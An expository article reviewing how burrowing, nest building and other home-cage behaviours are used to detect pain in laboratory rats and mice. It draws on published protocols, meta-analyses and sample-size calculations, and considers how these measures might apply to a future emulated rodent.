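# Burrowing, nest building and other home-cage behaviour as signs of pain in virtual rodents

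## Why measure pain by what a rodent stops doing?

Healthy laboratory rats and mice dig, build nests, groom and run without training. They tend to do less of all this when they are in pain, and researchers use the decline to detect pain in animals that cannot describe it, mostly when testing drugs or caring for animals after surgery. The same measures could one day matter for a virtual rodent, meaning a computer model of one animal's brain that controls a simulated body in simulated surroundings. No such rodent appears to exist yet, so we can only draw conclusions about one by reasoning from living animals.

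Doctors can ask people how much pain they are in. The answer isn't a direct measurement, since nobody has access to another's experience, but *Recognition and Alleviation of Pain in Laboratory Animals* (US National Research Council, 2009) treats it as the nearest thing to a gold standard. Rats and mice can't describe their pain, so vets and technicians judge it by how the animal looks and behaves, and can also use bodily signs of stress such as hormone levels, heart rate, blood pressure and an unkempt coat. Rats and mice are also prey animals and tend to hide weakness. *Grimace scale, burrowing, and nest building for the assessment of post-surgical pain* (Aulehner, Leenaars and colleagues, 2022) counts this among the main obstacles to assessing pain, and notes that an observer's presence may change the animal's behaviour.

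An emulated rat would be even harder to examine than a living one. It would have no adrenal glands, heart or fur unless somebody modelled them, and a modelled heart would speed up in pain only if somebody had modelled that link as well. It would still have behaviour, and researchers would also have a complete record of every simulated neuron's activity, which they cannot get from a living rat. However, identifying pain from that record may not be simple.

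### Nociception, pain and distress

Actual or threatened tissue damage excites specialised nerve endings called nociceptors, which send signals to the spinal cord and on through the brainstem and thalamus to the cortex. This detection and signalling of harm is called nociception. Pain, by contrast, is an experience. Since 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has defined it as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling such an experience.

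Pain can occur without a harmful stimulus, and an animal can respond to a harmful stimulus without feeling pain. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) gives the example of phantom limb pain, which amputees feel in a limb they no longer have. An animal with a severed spinal cord still pulls its hind paw away from a harmful stimulus, although no signal from the paw can reach the brain. At the start of the twentieth century, the physiologists Woodworth and Sherrington severed the brainstem of deeply anaesthetised animals at the midbrain, which disconnects the cortex and leaves the animal permanently unconscious. The animals still responded to harmful stimuli with an elaborate display, occasionally including cries. The National Research Council holds that such an animal feels no pain.

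A model of little more than a rat's spinal cord could convincingly jerk a virtual paw off a virtual hot plate, so this movement alone can't settle whether a virtual rat is in pain. A full recording of its brain wouldn't settle it either. In a note to its definition of pain, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) warns that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain. In people, the unpleasantness of pain is associated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, but the National Research Council points out that clearly painless conditions can activate these regions too.

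Researchers disagree about how readily to attribute pain even to living rodents. The National Research Council treats nociceptive responses in any vertebrate as likely signs of pain, partly because the evidence for mammals is strong and partly because wrongly denying pain would have serious ethical consequences. Deuis, Dvorakova and Vetter (2017) take the stricter view, in *Methods Used to Evaluate Pain Behaviors in Rodents*, that animal experiments measure nociception or "pain-like" behaviour and that the word "pain" is rarely appropriate. For living rats, the Council's position is stronger because a rat's forebrain resembles ours in structure and in its response to harmful stimuli. That argument applies to an emulated rat only to the extent that the emulation reproduces how the forebrain works.

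Distress is broader than pain, which is only one of its causes. The National Research Council's *Recognition and Alleviation of Distress in Laboratory Animals* (2008) found no universally accepted definition, but most definitions describe an aversive state in which coping has failed to return the animal to normal. A needle prick hurts briefly without causing distress. Months of arthritis may well cause it, and so may an infection after surgery, through fever and general illness as much as soreness. A rat that has stopped digging could be in pain, ill or frightened, and the undisturbed gravel does not show which.

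### Tests that provoke a response

Most pain research in rodents has relied on evoked tests, in which an experimenter applies a stimulus and records the withdrawal. The standard one for touch uses von Frey filaments, plastic hairs that each buckle at a known force. Deuis and colleagues describe the procedure. The experimenter puts a mouse in a small cage with a mesh floor, waits for it to settle, and presses a filament against the sole of a hind paw until it buckles, typically at somewhere between 0.2 and 13.7 millinewtons. The pressure lasts two to five seconds. If the mouse jerks, licks or shakes the paw, a weaker filament comes next; if it does nothing, a stronger one. From the run of responses the experimenter calculates the force at which withdrawal is as likely as not:

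threshold (in grams) = 10^(X + kd) / 10^4

Here X is the value of the last filament in logarithmic units, d is the average step between filaments in the same units, and k is a number looked up in a table for each pattern of responses. If the threshold falls after an injury, the paw has become more sensitive. Other evoked tests heat the paw with a beam of light (the Hargreaves test) or squeeze it with a probe (the Randall-Selitto test).

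Such tests have had some success. *Preclinical Neuropathic Pain Assessment* (Fisher, Lanigan and colleagues, 2021) lists four medicines, including gabapentin and duloxetine, that relieve nerve pain in patients and also reduce sensitivity in rodents. It also gives a long list of compounds that worked in rodents but failed in the clinic. Many of those failed because of side effects, which a paw-withdrawal test could not have detected, so the list is weaker evidence against the tests than it looks.

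A stronger objection is that the filament test measures how a paw responds to being poked and can miss spontaneous pain, the kind that is there when nobody is touching the animal. *“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* (Cobos and Portillo-Salido, 2013) reviews evidence for this. A rat in lasting pain will come to prefer a chamber where it has received an effective painkiller. In the filament test, adenosine makes the paws of rodents with nerve injuries less sensitive to touch, but rats with nerve injuries developed no preference for the chamber where they had received it. In patients, too, adenosine reduced sensitivity to touch but left overall pain unchanged.

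Reflex tests also have practical problems. In the von Frey test the animal moves freely, but someone has to carry it to a mesh cage, where a mouse can take an hour or more to settle. The Randall-Selitto test requires restraint. The experimenter must then judge whether a paw moved because the stimulus was unpleasant, because it tickled, or because the mouse was about to walk off. A drug that impairs movement can suppress the reflex and so be mistaken for a painkiller. An emulation would eliminate carrying and restraint, since software could press a virtual filament on a virtual paw with exactly the same force every time. But it would not make a reflex more informative about spontaneous pain, or about the broken sleep, low mood and abandoned activities that often come with chronic pain in people.

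### Leaving the animal alone

The alternative is to let the animal behave freely and record what it does less of. *Climbing behavior by mice as an endpoint for preclinical assessment* (2023) defines pain-depressed behaviours as those that decrease in rate, frequency or intensity after a harmful stimulus. The behaviour needs a high baseline, meaning that a healthy animal does it a lot, because otherwise it has little room to decrease. Rodents, for instance, explore a new box far more than they walk about their own cage. Cobos and Portillo-Salido report that hind-limb inflammation consistently reduces exploration, while its effect on walking in the home cage varies from study to study.

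This also avoids the problem with sedatives. A drug that makes a mouse drowsy may abolish its withdrawal reflex, but it will not make the mouse start exploring again. Stimulants pose the opposite problem, because they can increase exploration without relieving pain. Caffeine, which did not act as a painkiller in these experiments, increased exploration in both injured and uninjured animals, so an uninjured control group is enough to detect this effect.

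Digging and nest building may be among the first behaviours a caged animal in pain gives up, because it can put them off with little harm. A burrow protects a wild mouse from predators, but a mouse in a closed cage with constant food and water can safely go a night without digging. If it stops drinking, it is soon in serious trouble. Aulehner and colleagues therefore describe both activities as non-essential in the laboratory, and *Severity classification of repeated isoflurane anesthesia in C57BL/6JRj mice* (2017) calls them "luxury behavior", which appears only once more important needs are met. If so, pain too mild to stop an animal eating might still stop it digging. The reasoning is plausible but depends on the cage, since mice in a cold room need nests to keep warm.

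An experimenter can weigh the gravel in the morning instead of standing over the cage, which would put a wary animal on its guard. But this measures pain less directly. Cobos and Portillo-Salido offer two explanations for a decline: the animal may be avoiding movements that hurt, or continuing pain may have reduced its motivation. If the first is right, the animal may be comfortable as long as it keeps still. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* (2019) notes that mice also burrow less after anaesthesia or when they live on a grid floor, so a decline may not involve pain at all.

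### The comparison with daily living

Researchers often compare these behaviours to the "activities of daily living" that doctors ask patients about, such as washing, dressing and cooking. The comparison started in dementia research. *Assessing Burrowing, Nest Construction, and Hoarding in Mice* (Deacon, 2012) proposed these three behaviours as mouse counterparts of the everyday abilities that people begin to lose early in Alzheimer's disease. Pain researchers took up the idea, and it suits them fairly well because people with arthritis also fill in questionnaires about what their joints stop them doing. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* (2024) names four core outcomes for trials of painkillers: the intensity of pain, its interference with life, physical function, and change. A rodent's digging and running correspond roughly to interference and function.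 They don't provide a scale of intensity, so a mouse that digs half as much as before is not necessarily in half as much pain as one that has stopped.

Fisher and colleagues favour burrowing because it takes human judgement out of the scoring, but they concede that it has no direct counterpart in people. Unlike a rodent, a patient can also explain that she gave up gardening because of her knee and not out of boredom. Burrowing is an imperfect match for washing and dressing, because people cannot easily do without those activities, while digging is useful as a measure largely because a caged mouse can do without it. A hobby might be a closer match. Cobos and Portillo-Salido suggest something similar for wheel running. Many researchers regard it as recreation for rodents, so a decrease in running might reflect a loss of pleasure.

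The tests' origin in dementia research matters for emulation. Mice with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, dig and nest very little, and researchers don't take this as a sign of pain. An emulated mouse with a badly modelled hippocampus might dig and nest just as little without being in pain.

### A rodent in software

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain from measurements of its structure and the properties of its cells. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation need only produce the right outputs from given inputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The difference matters greatly for pain, because a programmer could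 train a network on videos of injured mice until its cartoon mouse dug less whenever a variable called "injury" went up. The decline might be lifelike, but it would be evidence only of what was in the training data. In a faithful emulation, the decline would have to come from the same circuits that produce it in the animal. Work towards this for mice was still at the proof-of-concept stage in 2025.

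To dig, a brain model needs a virtual body that turns its motor signals into movement and returns sensations, such as pressure on the forepaws and the resistance of whatever they push against. Studying pain also requires the body to have something that functions like nociceptors. Without it, an experimenter could break a virtual leg and no signal of harm would reach the brain, though the animal might still limp for purely mechanical reasons. The body should also supply hormones and other circulating signals, which Zanichelli and colleagues include among the inputs the model brain should receive.

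The virtual habitat is everything outside the virtual rodent's body, including the floor, walls, temperature, light and any substrate (loose material that an animal can dig or displace). Grains of sand have to move when the rat pushes them, so a picture of sand on the floor is not enough.

A drop in burrowing can indicate pain only if the animal has material to dig and has dug it when well. A virtual rat that spends a simulated night on a bare, hard floor will score zero whether it is healthy or has an inflamed paw, because it has nothing to burrow in. Even living rodents can fail to dig for reasons unrelated to injury. Deacon found that rats, gerbils and hamsters would dig out substantial amounts of sand or gravel, but Egyptian spiny mice would not. It emerged only afterwards that this species does not burrow in the wild, where the ground is often hard rock. Two related species of spiny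 mouse that burrow in the wild also burrowed in the laboratory.

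## How does the burrowing test work, and how well does it detect pain?

A healthy rat that finds a tube full of gravel will usually start emptying it. The burrowing test measures how many grams it removes. An experimenter weighs the full tube, leaves it with the animal for a set time and weighs it again. "Burrowing" in this research means scraping and kicking loose material out of a ready-made tunnel, not digging a new one.

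### The procedure in rats

*Cross-centre replication of suppressed burrowing behaviour as an ethologically relevant pain outcome* (Wodarski, Delaney and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that eight laboratories followed with small local changes. The tube is 32 cm long and 10 cm across, closed at one end, and holds 2.5 kg of gravel or sand. Its open end is raised 6 cm above the cage floor because, as Deuis and colleagues explain, an animal could otherwise spill the contents without burrowing. The laboratories left out bedding because it is hard to separate from the gravel afterwards. Most also removed food and water during the hour-long test, since eating and drinking might distract the rats.

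The rats first practise in pairs for two or three sessions of one to two hours. If a pair hardly digs, the experimenter swaps one of the two for a rat from a pair that digs more, hoping it will encourage its new partner. Each rat then digs alone for one to three one-hour sessions to establish its baseline, and the experimenter divides the rats into groups with a similar mix of good and poor burrowers. One group receives the painful injection, while the others receive a control injection or none. The one-hour sessions resume the next day, and each rat's score is the weight of material it removes minus its baseline.

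The weights would be hard to interpret without subtracting each rat's baseline. Before any injection, the rats in Wodarski and colleagues' study removed between 0 and 2,286 g in an hour, averaging 1,113 g. A rat that removes 300 g may be in pain, or that may be its normal amount.

Some laboratories avoid the problem by excluding poor burrowers before the experiment begins. Muralidharan, Kuo and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Burrowing and Stimuli-Evoked Pain Behaviors as End-Points in Rat Models*, trained rats for two days in pairs and three days alone, and kept only those that dug more than about 450 g on at least two of the three days alone. This excluded 20 of the 76 rats.

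Excluding poor burrowers may be unnecessary. Wodarski and colleagues analysed all 249 of their rats, then only the 200 that had dug out at least 500 g of gravel at baseline. Burrowing fell and recovered in much the same way in both analyses, so they advise keeping the poor burrowers, partly because discarding animals from small groups can bias a result. About one rat in five in this study dug out less than 500 g while healthy, and a faithful emulation of such a rat should also burrow little, even when it is not in pain.

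Rats may not need training before the test. In *Burrowing as an Index of Inflammatory Pain in Male vs. Female Rats*, Craft gave untrained rats gravel for an hour a day and found that inflamed paws still suppressed burrowing for two or three days. Skipping training would make the test easier to simulate, because a virtual rat with no companion could not practise in a pair.

### From brain disease to pain

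Deacon and colleagues introduced the test in 2001 to study mice with prion disease, a fatal degeneration of the brain. Mice get a smaller tube and, often, food pellets in place of gravel. *Hyperthermia elevates brain temperature and improves behavioural signs in animal models* follows Deacon's protocol, using a tube 20 cm long and just under 7 cm wide that starts with 300 g of pellets. The experimenters weigh the pellets left in the tube after two hours and again after 24.

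Pain researchers took up the test about a decade later, and their interest is still growing, according to Dodds, Fattori and colleagues (2025) in *WERF Endometriosis Phenome and Biobanking Harmonisation Project for Experimental Models in Endometriosis*. In 2010 Jirkof and colleagues used it on mice recovering from abdominal surgery. According to Aulehner and colleagues, they gave each mouse about 140 g of pellets for two hours and filmed it to record how long it took to start burrowing and how much it removed. Surgery affected the mice's burrowing, and treatment appears to help. *Subcutaneous and orally self-administered high-dose carprofen shows favorable pharmacokinetic and tolerability profiles* (2024) cites a finding that mice given the painkiller carprofen after such an operation started burrowing sooner than untreated mice. Carprofen did not change burrowing in the 2024 study's own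 mice, which makes it less likely that the drug just encourages all mice to dig.

Andrews and colleagues followed in 2012 with a burrowing test that used rats and 2.5 kg of gravel. The rats burrowed less after nerve injuries and when a paw was inflamed. Since rats dig with their paws, it was unclear whether they burrowed less because moving hurt or because they had lost motivation.

Muralidharan and colleagues favour lost motivation as the explanation, noting that abdominal surgery also reduces burrowing although it does not touch the hind legs. But a mouse with a fresh belly wound might well find kicking painful, which weakens this evidence. Deseure and Hans provide better evidence. They tied off a nerve in the faces of rats, which should leave the legs working normally, and the rats still removed fewer food pellets over four hours. However, the rats had to put their sore faces into the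 tube, so burrowing itself may still have hurt. In an emulation, researchers could test the explanations more directly by blocking signals from the injured part only while the animal was digging. If pain from the movement were the obstacle, burrowing should increase immediately, whereas a loss of motivation might take longer to lift.

### One protocol in eight laboratories

Wodarski and colleagues tested whether the effect could be reproduced in different laboratories. They induced inflammatory pain by injecting complete Freund's adjuvant, a mixture that provokes a strong immune reaction, into the sole of one hind paw. They chose this method because it probably causes spontaneous pain, as the adjuvant did in a person who was accidentally injected with it. Laboratories in Europe, Japan and the United States ran a total of 11 studies in 2013 and 2014, all on male rats.

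Wodarski and colleagues report that a day after the injection, the rats with inflamed paws removed 374 g less than at baseline (95% interval 269 to 479 g), a fall of about a third. Burrowing then recovered gradually over ten days.

Results from the individual studies were less consistent. Seven of the 11 found a significant decline on the first day. At the drug company Grünenthal in Germany, the inflamed rats dug 898 g less than at baseline, while at the University of Manchester they dug 392 g more. The abstract calls the effect robust and reproducible, but the more cautious discussion reports a partial replication at six of the eight centres. FORRT's *Spontaneous burrowing behaviour in the rat is reduced by peripheral nerve injury*, a catalogue entry on Andrews and colleagues' original result, lists the replication as mixed, which seems the fairest description.

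Body weight and burrowing material may help explain the difference. Lighter rats showed a larger decline, perhaps because all the rats received the same dose and it inflamed small paws more. The decline also looked larger with finer material. But the study was not designed to test either factor, and only one laboratory used sand, so both explanations need further experiments. Swollen paws could also have revealed to the experimenter which rats had received the adjuvant. This would be a serious weakness in a reflex test, but here the result is a weight read from a scale, so the experimenter's expectations could affect it only through how he or she handled the animals.

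### The pooled evidence

Zhang, Barakat and colleagues searched four databases in 2020 and found 48 suitable studies for their paper *Systematic review and meta-analysis of studies in which burrowing behaviour was assessed* (2022). Forty-five of the studies, covering 3,232 rats and mice, reported enough data to pool.

A fall of 300 g from a tube of gravel and a fall of 30 g from a tube of pellets can't go straight into the same average. Zhang and colleagues therefore converted each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups:

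standardised mean difference = (average of injured group − average of control group) / standard deviation within groups

A value of −1 means the injured animals dug one standard deviation less than the controls. The version used also includes a small correction for groups with few animals.

In rats, only two types of condition had enough experiments to pool: paw inflammation and nerve injury, in which a peripheral nerve is cut or constricted to cause lasting pain. Across 33 comparisons, the standardised mean difference was −1.39 (95% interval −1.78 to −1.01), a large effect by the usual standards. If the weights of material dug out in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the average injured rat digs less than about 92% of healthy rats, but in about one in six randomly chosen pairs, the injured rat will have dug more than the healthy one. Because of this overlap, a group result does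 not translate directly into a diagnosis for a single animal, although comparing each rat with its own baseline reduces the problem.

The figure of −1.39 may also overstate how well the test detects pain, because where a study had measured burrowing on several days, Zhang and colleagues used the day with the largest difference. A researcher who tests on another day should therefore expect a smaller decline. However, removing the outliers or the studies with a high risk of bias hardly changed the figure.

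The effect was somewhat larger for inflammation (−1.53) than for nerve injury (−1.16), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Strain seemed to matter more. Sprague-Dawley rats, the most common strain in these experiments, had an effect of −1.78 (interval −2.25 to −1.31). The pooled results for Wistar and Wistar Hannover rats were not significant, although nerve injury analysed on its own did reduce burrowing in Wistar Hannover rats. There were few experiments on Wistar rats, and Wodarski and colleagues saw no obvious difference between Wistar and Sprague-Dawley rats under a shared protocol, so it is too early to conclude that Wistar rats keep burrowing when in pain. Gravel and sand gave similar results. Only one rat study used food pellets, which earlier work suggested rats do not readily burrow, and it also found a decline.

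All 33 comparisons used male rats. This is a serious gap, because some forms of chronic pain are more common in women. Craft has since tested both sexes and found that healthy females burrow more avidly than males. Inflammation in one hind paw stopped nearly all the males from burrowing on the first day, but it took inflammation in both hind paws to do the same in females. A researcher who knew only the results from males might therefore wrongly conclude that an emulated female digging with a sore paw was comfortable.

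### Burrowing and paw withdrawal

The effect of nerve injury on paw sensitivity, measured with the filament test, correlated only weakly with its effect on burrowing. Zhang and colleagues examined 12 comparisons in which the same animals had taken both tests, and differences in paw sensitivity accounted for about 14% of the variation in the effect on burrowing (R squared = 0.14). If the two tests measured the same thing, the injuries that made paws most sensitive should also have reduced burrowing the most.

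A weak correlation between burrowing and the filament test could mean that burrowing detects spontaneous pain that the filament test misses, as intended, or that burrowing is simply a noisy measure. Muralidharan and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation. Burrowing fell by 30–50% in their injured rats, but the size of the fall varied considerably between batches, while paw sensitivity hardly varied. Because almost every injured rat had a similarly sensitive paw, a correlation would have been hard to detect even if burrowing and paw sensitivity were related. Their failure to find one in nerve-injured rats is therefore poor evidence that the two tests measure different things, or that sore paws had nothing to do with the decline in burrowing.

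### Do painkillers restore burrowing?

An animal may burrow less for many reasons besides pain, so researchers give it a painkiller and see whether it burrows more again. Zhang and colleagues pooled 69 such comparisons in rats, covering anti-inflammatory drugs, opioids, and the nerve-pain medicines gabapentin and pregabalin. In the table, a positive number means treated rats burrowed more than untreated rats with the same condition.

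| Drug given to rats in pain | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three classes together | 0.58 | 0.34 to 0.82 |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs | 0.79 | 0.48 to 1.11 |
| Pregabalin | 1.01 | 0.53 to 1.50 |
| Gabapentin | 0.13 | −0.43 to 0.69 |
| Morphine | 0.64 | 0.36 to 0.93 |

Morphine restored burrowing but tramadol did not, so opioids as a class did not restore it. Side effects are probably at least part of the reason, because a rat that is free of pain can still be too drowsy to burrow. Opioids reduced burrowing even in healthy rats, by 0.45 standard deviations, and higher doses of morphine, tramadol and gabapentin reduced it in injured rats.

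A drug's effect on burrowing also depends on the painful condition. Morphine increased burrowing in rats with joint disease or nerve injuries, but in Zhang and colleagues' data it had no effect in rats with inflamed paws. Craft later found that both morphine and the anti-inflammatory drug ketoprofen increased burrowing in rats with inflamed paws when given before each of five daily tests. Drug effects were also clearer in experiments with gravel than in those with sand, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the material itself may not have caused the difference.

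A more fundamental doubt is whether the average effect of the drugs is real. Researchers may publish successful drug trials but not unsuccessful ones, which would make the published average too high. A standard check is to plot each result against the size of its experiment. Without this bias, the results of small experiments should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If one side has too few results, a method called trim-and-fill adds hypothetical experiments to balance the two sides, then recalculates the average.

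The method added no experiments to the analysis of injury. In the drug analysis, which this time combined rats and mice, it added 33 experiments to the existing 107. This lowered the average effect from 0.51 to 0.03 (interval −0.19 to 0.25), which amounts to no effect.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the method probably overcorrected. An uneven plot can also arise when experiments differ in quality or when drugs truly differ in their effects, and Egger's test, another common check, found no unevenness. They add that most of the 33 imaginary experiments would have had statistically significant results, while publication bias usually hides results that are not significant.

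This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't justify trusting the original average of 0.51. The added experiments lower the average, so the significant ones among them must be cases where a painkiller made animals burrow less, and a researcher might be just as reluctant to publish those. A better reason to distrust both averages is that they mix drugs and doses that sedate rats with others that don't. Results for single drugs are more informative. For example, higher doses of ibuprofen restored more burrowing in injured rats without reducing it in healthy ones, which neither sedation nor a general urge to dig would explain.

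Poor reporting limits confidence in all these results. Only 43% of the reports mentioned blinding, and 14% mentioned hiding the group assignments from the people who allocated the animals. However, the injury experiments that reported these precautions found effects about as large as those that did not, so the finding that painful injuries reduce burrowing in male rats looks secure. The evidence that painkillers reverse the decline is good for a few drugs but doubtful for the rest.

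### How many rats does an experiment need?

Zhang and colleagues show how to use their results to plan an experiment. For rats with an inflamed paw, the pooled effect was −1.62, with an interval of −2.07 to −1.18. A cautious researcher plans for the smallest effect in that range, 1.18, ignoring the minus sign. The usual approximation for the number of animals in each of two groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

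Here d is the expected standardised mean difference. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With d = 1.18:

n = 15.68 / 1.39 ≈ 11.3

The formula assumes that the researcher already knows how widely burrowing varies among rats. In practice, the researcher must estimate this from the same few animals, which raises the number needed to a little over 12 per group. Rounding up gives 13 per group, or 26 in total. Planning for the central estimate of 1.62 would give only seven or eight per group.

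The multicentre study was planned around an optimistic estimate of this kind. A small pilot experiment had found a difference of 952 g with a standard deviation of 549 g, an effect size of 1.73, and the planners concluded that seven rats per group would be enough. If the true effect size is 1.18, groups of seven will miss it about half the time. Wodarski and colleagues acknowledge that some of their studies were too small. The four failures out of 11 are therefore weaker evidence against the test than they first appear, though small groups would not explain why the Manchester rats dug more than before.

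It would be easy to run 13 copies of one emulated rat, but the calculation assumes 13 different animals. The copies could show how consistently that one rat responds to an inflamed paw, but not how rats in general respond.

### Why mice are less clear

Zhang and colleagues found only 22 comparisons of injured and healthy mice, across ten painful conditions and six materials, and did not pool them. Some experimenters recorded both how much a mouse dug and how long it took to start, while others recorded only how much it dug. Zhang and colleagues therefore left open whether burrowing is a suitable measure of pain in mice.

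The most detailed study is Shepherd, Cloud and colleagues (2018), *Deficits in Burrowing Behaviors Are Associated With Mouse Models…*. They filled a short acrylic tube with 50 g of corncob bedding, the same bedding used in the home cage, and gave each mouse 15 minutes with it. Healthy mice removed about 90% of the bedding when the tube was red, a colour that mice see poorly and so probably experience as darkness. With a transparent tube in a lit room, they removed 45% on average, and individual mice ranged from 8% to 76%. Switching off the lights restored most of the burrowing. A virtual mouse that can see could therefore burrow less because the tube is transparent, even if it is not in pain.

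With the red tube in place, the researchers cut two of the three branches of the sciatic nerve in one hind leg. Five days later, injured mice of both sexes burrowed less than mice given a sham operation. Gabapentin restored their burrowing within an hour and had no effect on the sham group. Mice with more sensitive paws burrowed less, with a correlation of −0.85 in males and −0.90 in females on the sixth day. These correlations are far stronger than the one in Zhang and colleagues' pooled data, but they come from only 12 males and eight females.

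Shepherd and colleagues tested the mice every day, and by the tenth day after surgery the injured animals were burrowing as much as the others, although their paws were still just as sensitive to the filaments. The researchers suspected that daily testing had made the difference disappear, so they repeated the experiment with a new group, leaving five days between tests. This time the injured mice kept burrowing less than the others until the experiment ended, 25 days after surgery.

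Frequent testing could have this effect in several ways. The mice might have grown used to the set-up, or found digging more rewarding with practice. Exercise can itself relieve pain. The mice might also have learned to dig without putting weight on the injured leg, in which case their score would have returned to normal without any reduction in pain. Shepherd and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. Researchers could do so in an emulation by restoring the same saved state before every session, which would remove all practice. If the deficit then persisted on days when a continuously running copy had recovered, that copy's recovery would have to come from something it gained in the earlier sessions.

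Shepherd and colleagues, however, found that mice burrowed as much as before when a hind paw was inflamed with complete Freund's adjuvant, at a dose that made the paw sensitive for a week or more. Burrowing also didn't change in mice given repeated doses of nitroglycerin, which researchers use to imitate migraine.

The inflamed mice probably felt some pain, because the same sort of injection made mice run less on a wheel in other experiments. The nerve injury that reduced burrowing, however, does not reduce wheel running, so an observer who relied on only one of these behaviours would have missed one of the two conditions.

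Mice and rats may respond differently, but the experiments also differed in dose and burrowing material. The mice received 10 micrograms of adjuvant, whereas rats usually receive 100 to 150, although a mouse's paw is much smaller. More importantly, corncob bedding is probably easier to move than gravel. If a healthy mouse can empty nine-tenths of the tube in 15 minutes, a mouse in moderate pain may manage it too, and the test will not distinguish between them. Shepherd and colleagues recognise that a material requiring more effort to dig might have revealed a deficit.

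Leaving the tube in the cage for too long also hides the difference between affected and healthy mice. In *Endometriosis leads to central nervous system-wide glial activation in a mouse model* (2023), the experimenters weighed the food pellets left in the tube at six points between 20 minutes and 24 hours. From about two weeks after the disease was induced, affected mice had removed less than healthy ones at every weighing except the last, by which time they had caught up.

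Too little practice can also give misleading results. Deacon found that healthy mice burrow more on their second attempt and stay at that level, so a mouse whose first attempt is used as its baseline could be in pain and still appear to improve. *Behavioral attenuation of marble burying and digging mirrors evoked and non-evoked phenotypes* (2026), another study of endometriosis in mice, describes a compromise in which the mice spent half an hour with an empty tube before a single test with 200 g of pellets. The experimenters weighed the pellets after two hours and again after 16. A camera also recorded when each mouse started and how long it spent in the tube during the first two hours, before slow diggers had time to catch up.

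## What does nest building show about pain in mice?

Aulehner and colleagues found 20 papers that used nests to look for signs of pain in mice after surgery, and ten that used burrowing. Nest building takes no training and little equipment, because a mouse given a pressed square of cotton will usually tear it up, gather the pieces and shape them into a nest. Pain could interrupt any of these steps, and the common tests focus on different ones.

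The same review found only one paper on nests in rats, which don't reliably build complex ones. Aulehner and colleagues suggest that mice are more motivated to build because they are smaller and need shelter more. An emulated rat that ignored its nesting cotton would therefore give little cause for concern, but an emulated mouse that did so might.

### Scoring the finished nest

The most common method is to leave a mouse with cotton overnight and score the nest in the morning. Many laboratories use Deacon's five-point scale, which is based on how much cotton the mouse has torn and the shape of the nest. *Effects of environmental enrichment on white matter glial responses* (2017) describes this scale in detail. Other laboratories look mainly at shape, as in *Gastrodia elata–Derived Parishin Extracts Attenuate Aging by Modulating Oxidative Stress* (2026), where the score runs from 0 to 5.

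| Score | Deacon's scale | Shape scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Material untouched |
| 1 | More than 90% of the cotton intact | Material disturbed but not made into a nest |
| 2 | 50–90% intact | Flat nest with few or no walls |
| 3 | Mostly shredded, but often no clear nest | Cup with recognisable walls |
| 4 | More than 90% torn, flat nest | Incomplete dome |
| 5 | More than 90% torn, with high walls around most of the nest | Complete dome with one small entrance |

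A score of 3 can mean no nest at all on Deacon's scale, but it means a cup with walls on the shape scale. The scores are also ranks, not amounts. If one mouse leaves its cotton alone and another builds a perfect nest, their average on Deacon's scale is 3, although neither mouse scored 3.

Scoring nests depends on human judgement, so researchers try to keep scorers from knowing which group each mouse belongs to. In *Effect of the Icelandic Mutation APPA673T in the Murine APP Gene* (2025), three people scored each nest without knowing the mouse's genetic type, and the researchers averaged their scores. A simulator could calculate the height of a nest's walls from the positions of the fibres, but someone would still have to decide how high the walls of a good nest should be.

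### Measuring the work instead

Weighing the cotton avoids most of this judgement. Garner, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Ketoprofen and Morphine on Pain-Related Depression of Nestlet Shredding*, hung a cotton square from the cage lid with a binder clip. The mouse had to stand on its hind legs to pull pieces off. The experimenters weighed whatever was still hanging and calculated:

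percentage removed = (starting weight − remaining weight) / starting weight × 100

If a 2.5 g cotton square weighs 0.8 g after half an hour, the mouse has removed 68% of it. Unlike a nest score, this percentage measures an amount, so 60% is twice as much as 30%. But the test measures only tearing, so a mouse could reach 100% without building anything.

Other tests measure how well a mouse gathers its material. Goldsborough, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral and transcriptional effects of age in HbSS-BERK humanized SCD mice*, placed two small cotton squares at opposite ends of a cage, 23 cm apart, and left the mouse alone for 90 minutes. They then measured the distance between the centres of the two pieces of cotton:

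consolidation = (change in distance / starting distance) × 100

If the pieces start 23 cm apart and end up 5.7 cm apart, the distance has fallen by 17.3 cm, which gives a consolidation of about 75% (17.3 / 23 × 100). A mouse gets 100% if it brings both pieces to the same spot and 0% if it moves neither. However, it could also get 0% if it makes a neat nest out of one piece and ignores the other.

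An earlier gathering test had a similar weakness. Experimenters scattered cotton across six zones of the cage and counted how many zones the mouse cleared, up to a maximum of five. When Garner and colleagues used this test, they saw healthy mice build what looked like good nests across four zones. Such a mouse could clear only two zones, so it would score no better than one that had barely started. Other mice gathered the cotton and later spread it out again. Because of these problems, the researchers hung the cotton from the lid, since a mouse cannot put back what it has torn off.

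In the time-to-integrate-to-nest test, the experimenter gives a little fresh material to a mouse that already has a nest, then checks whether the mouse has worked it into the nest within a set time, often ten minutes. The test is quick enough for a routine health check, but it is useful only if healthy mice usually pass. Durst, Arras and colleagues (2021), in *Lidocaine and bupivacaine as part of multimodal pain management*, gave mice four strips of paper. Even before surgery, females passed in only three of 120 observations and males in 13 of 120. After the procedures, females never passed and males passed twice. With so few passes at baseline, the test could hardly detect a decline. Researchers elsewhere have had better results with it.

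### Shredding after a painful injection

Garner and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence that pain reduces nest-related behaviour. They used 57 adult outbred ICR mice (30 males and 27 females), housed them alone and tested them during their dark, active period. Most experiments used 10 to 12 mice, and each mouse received every treatment, at least 72 hours apart, so the researchers could compare the same mouse's behaviour across treatments.

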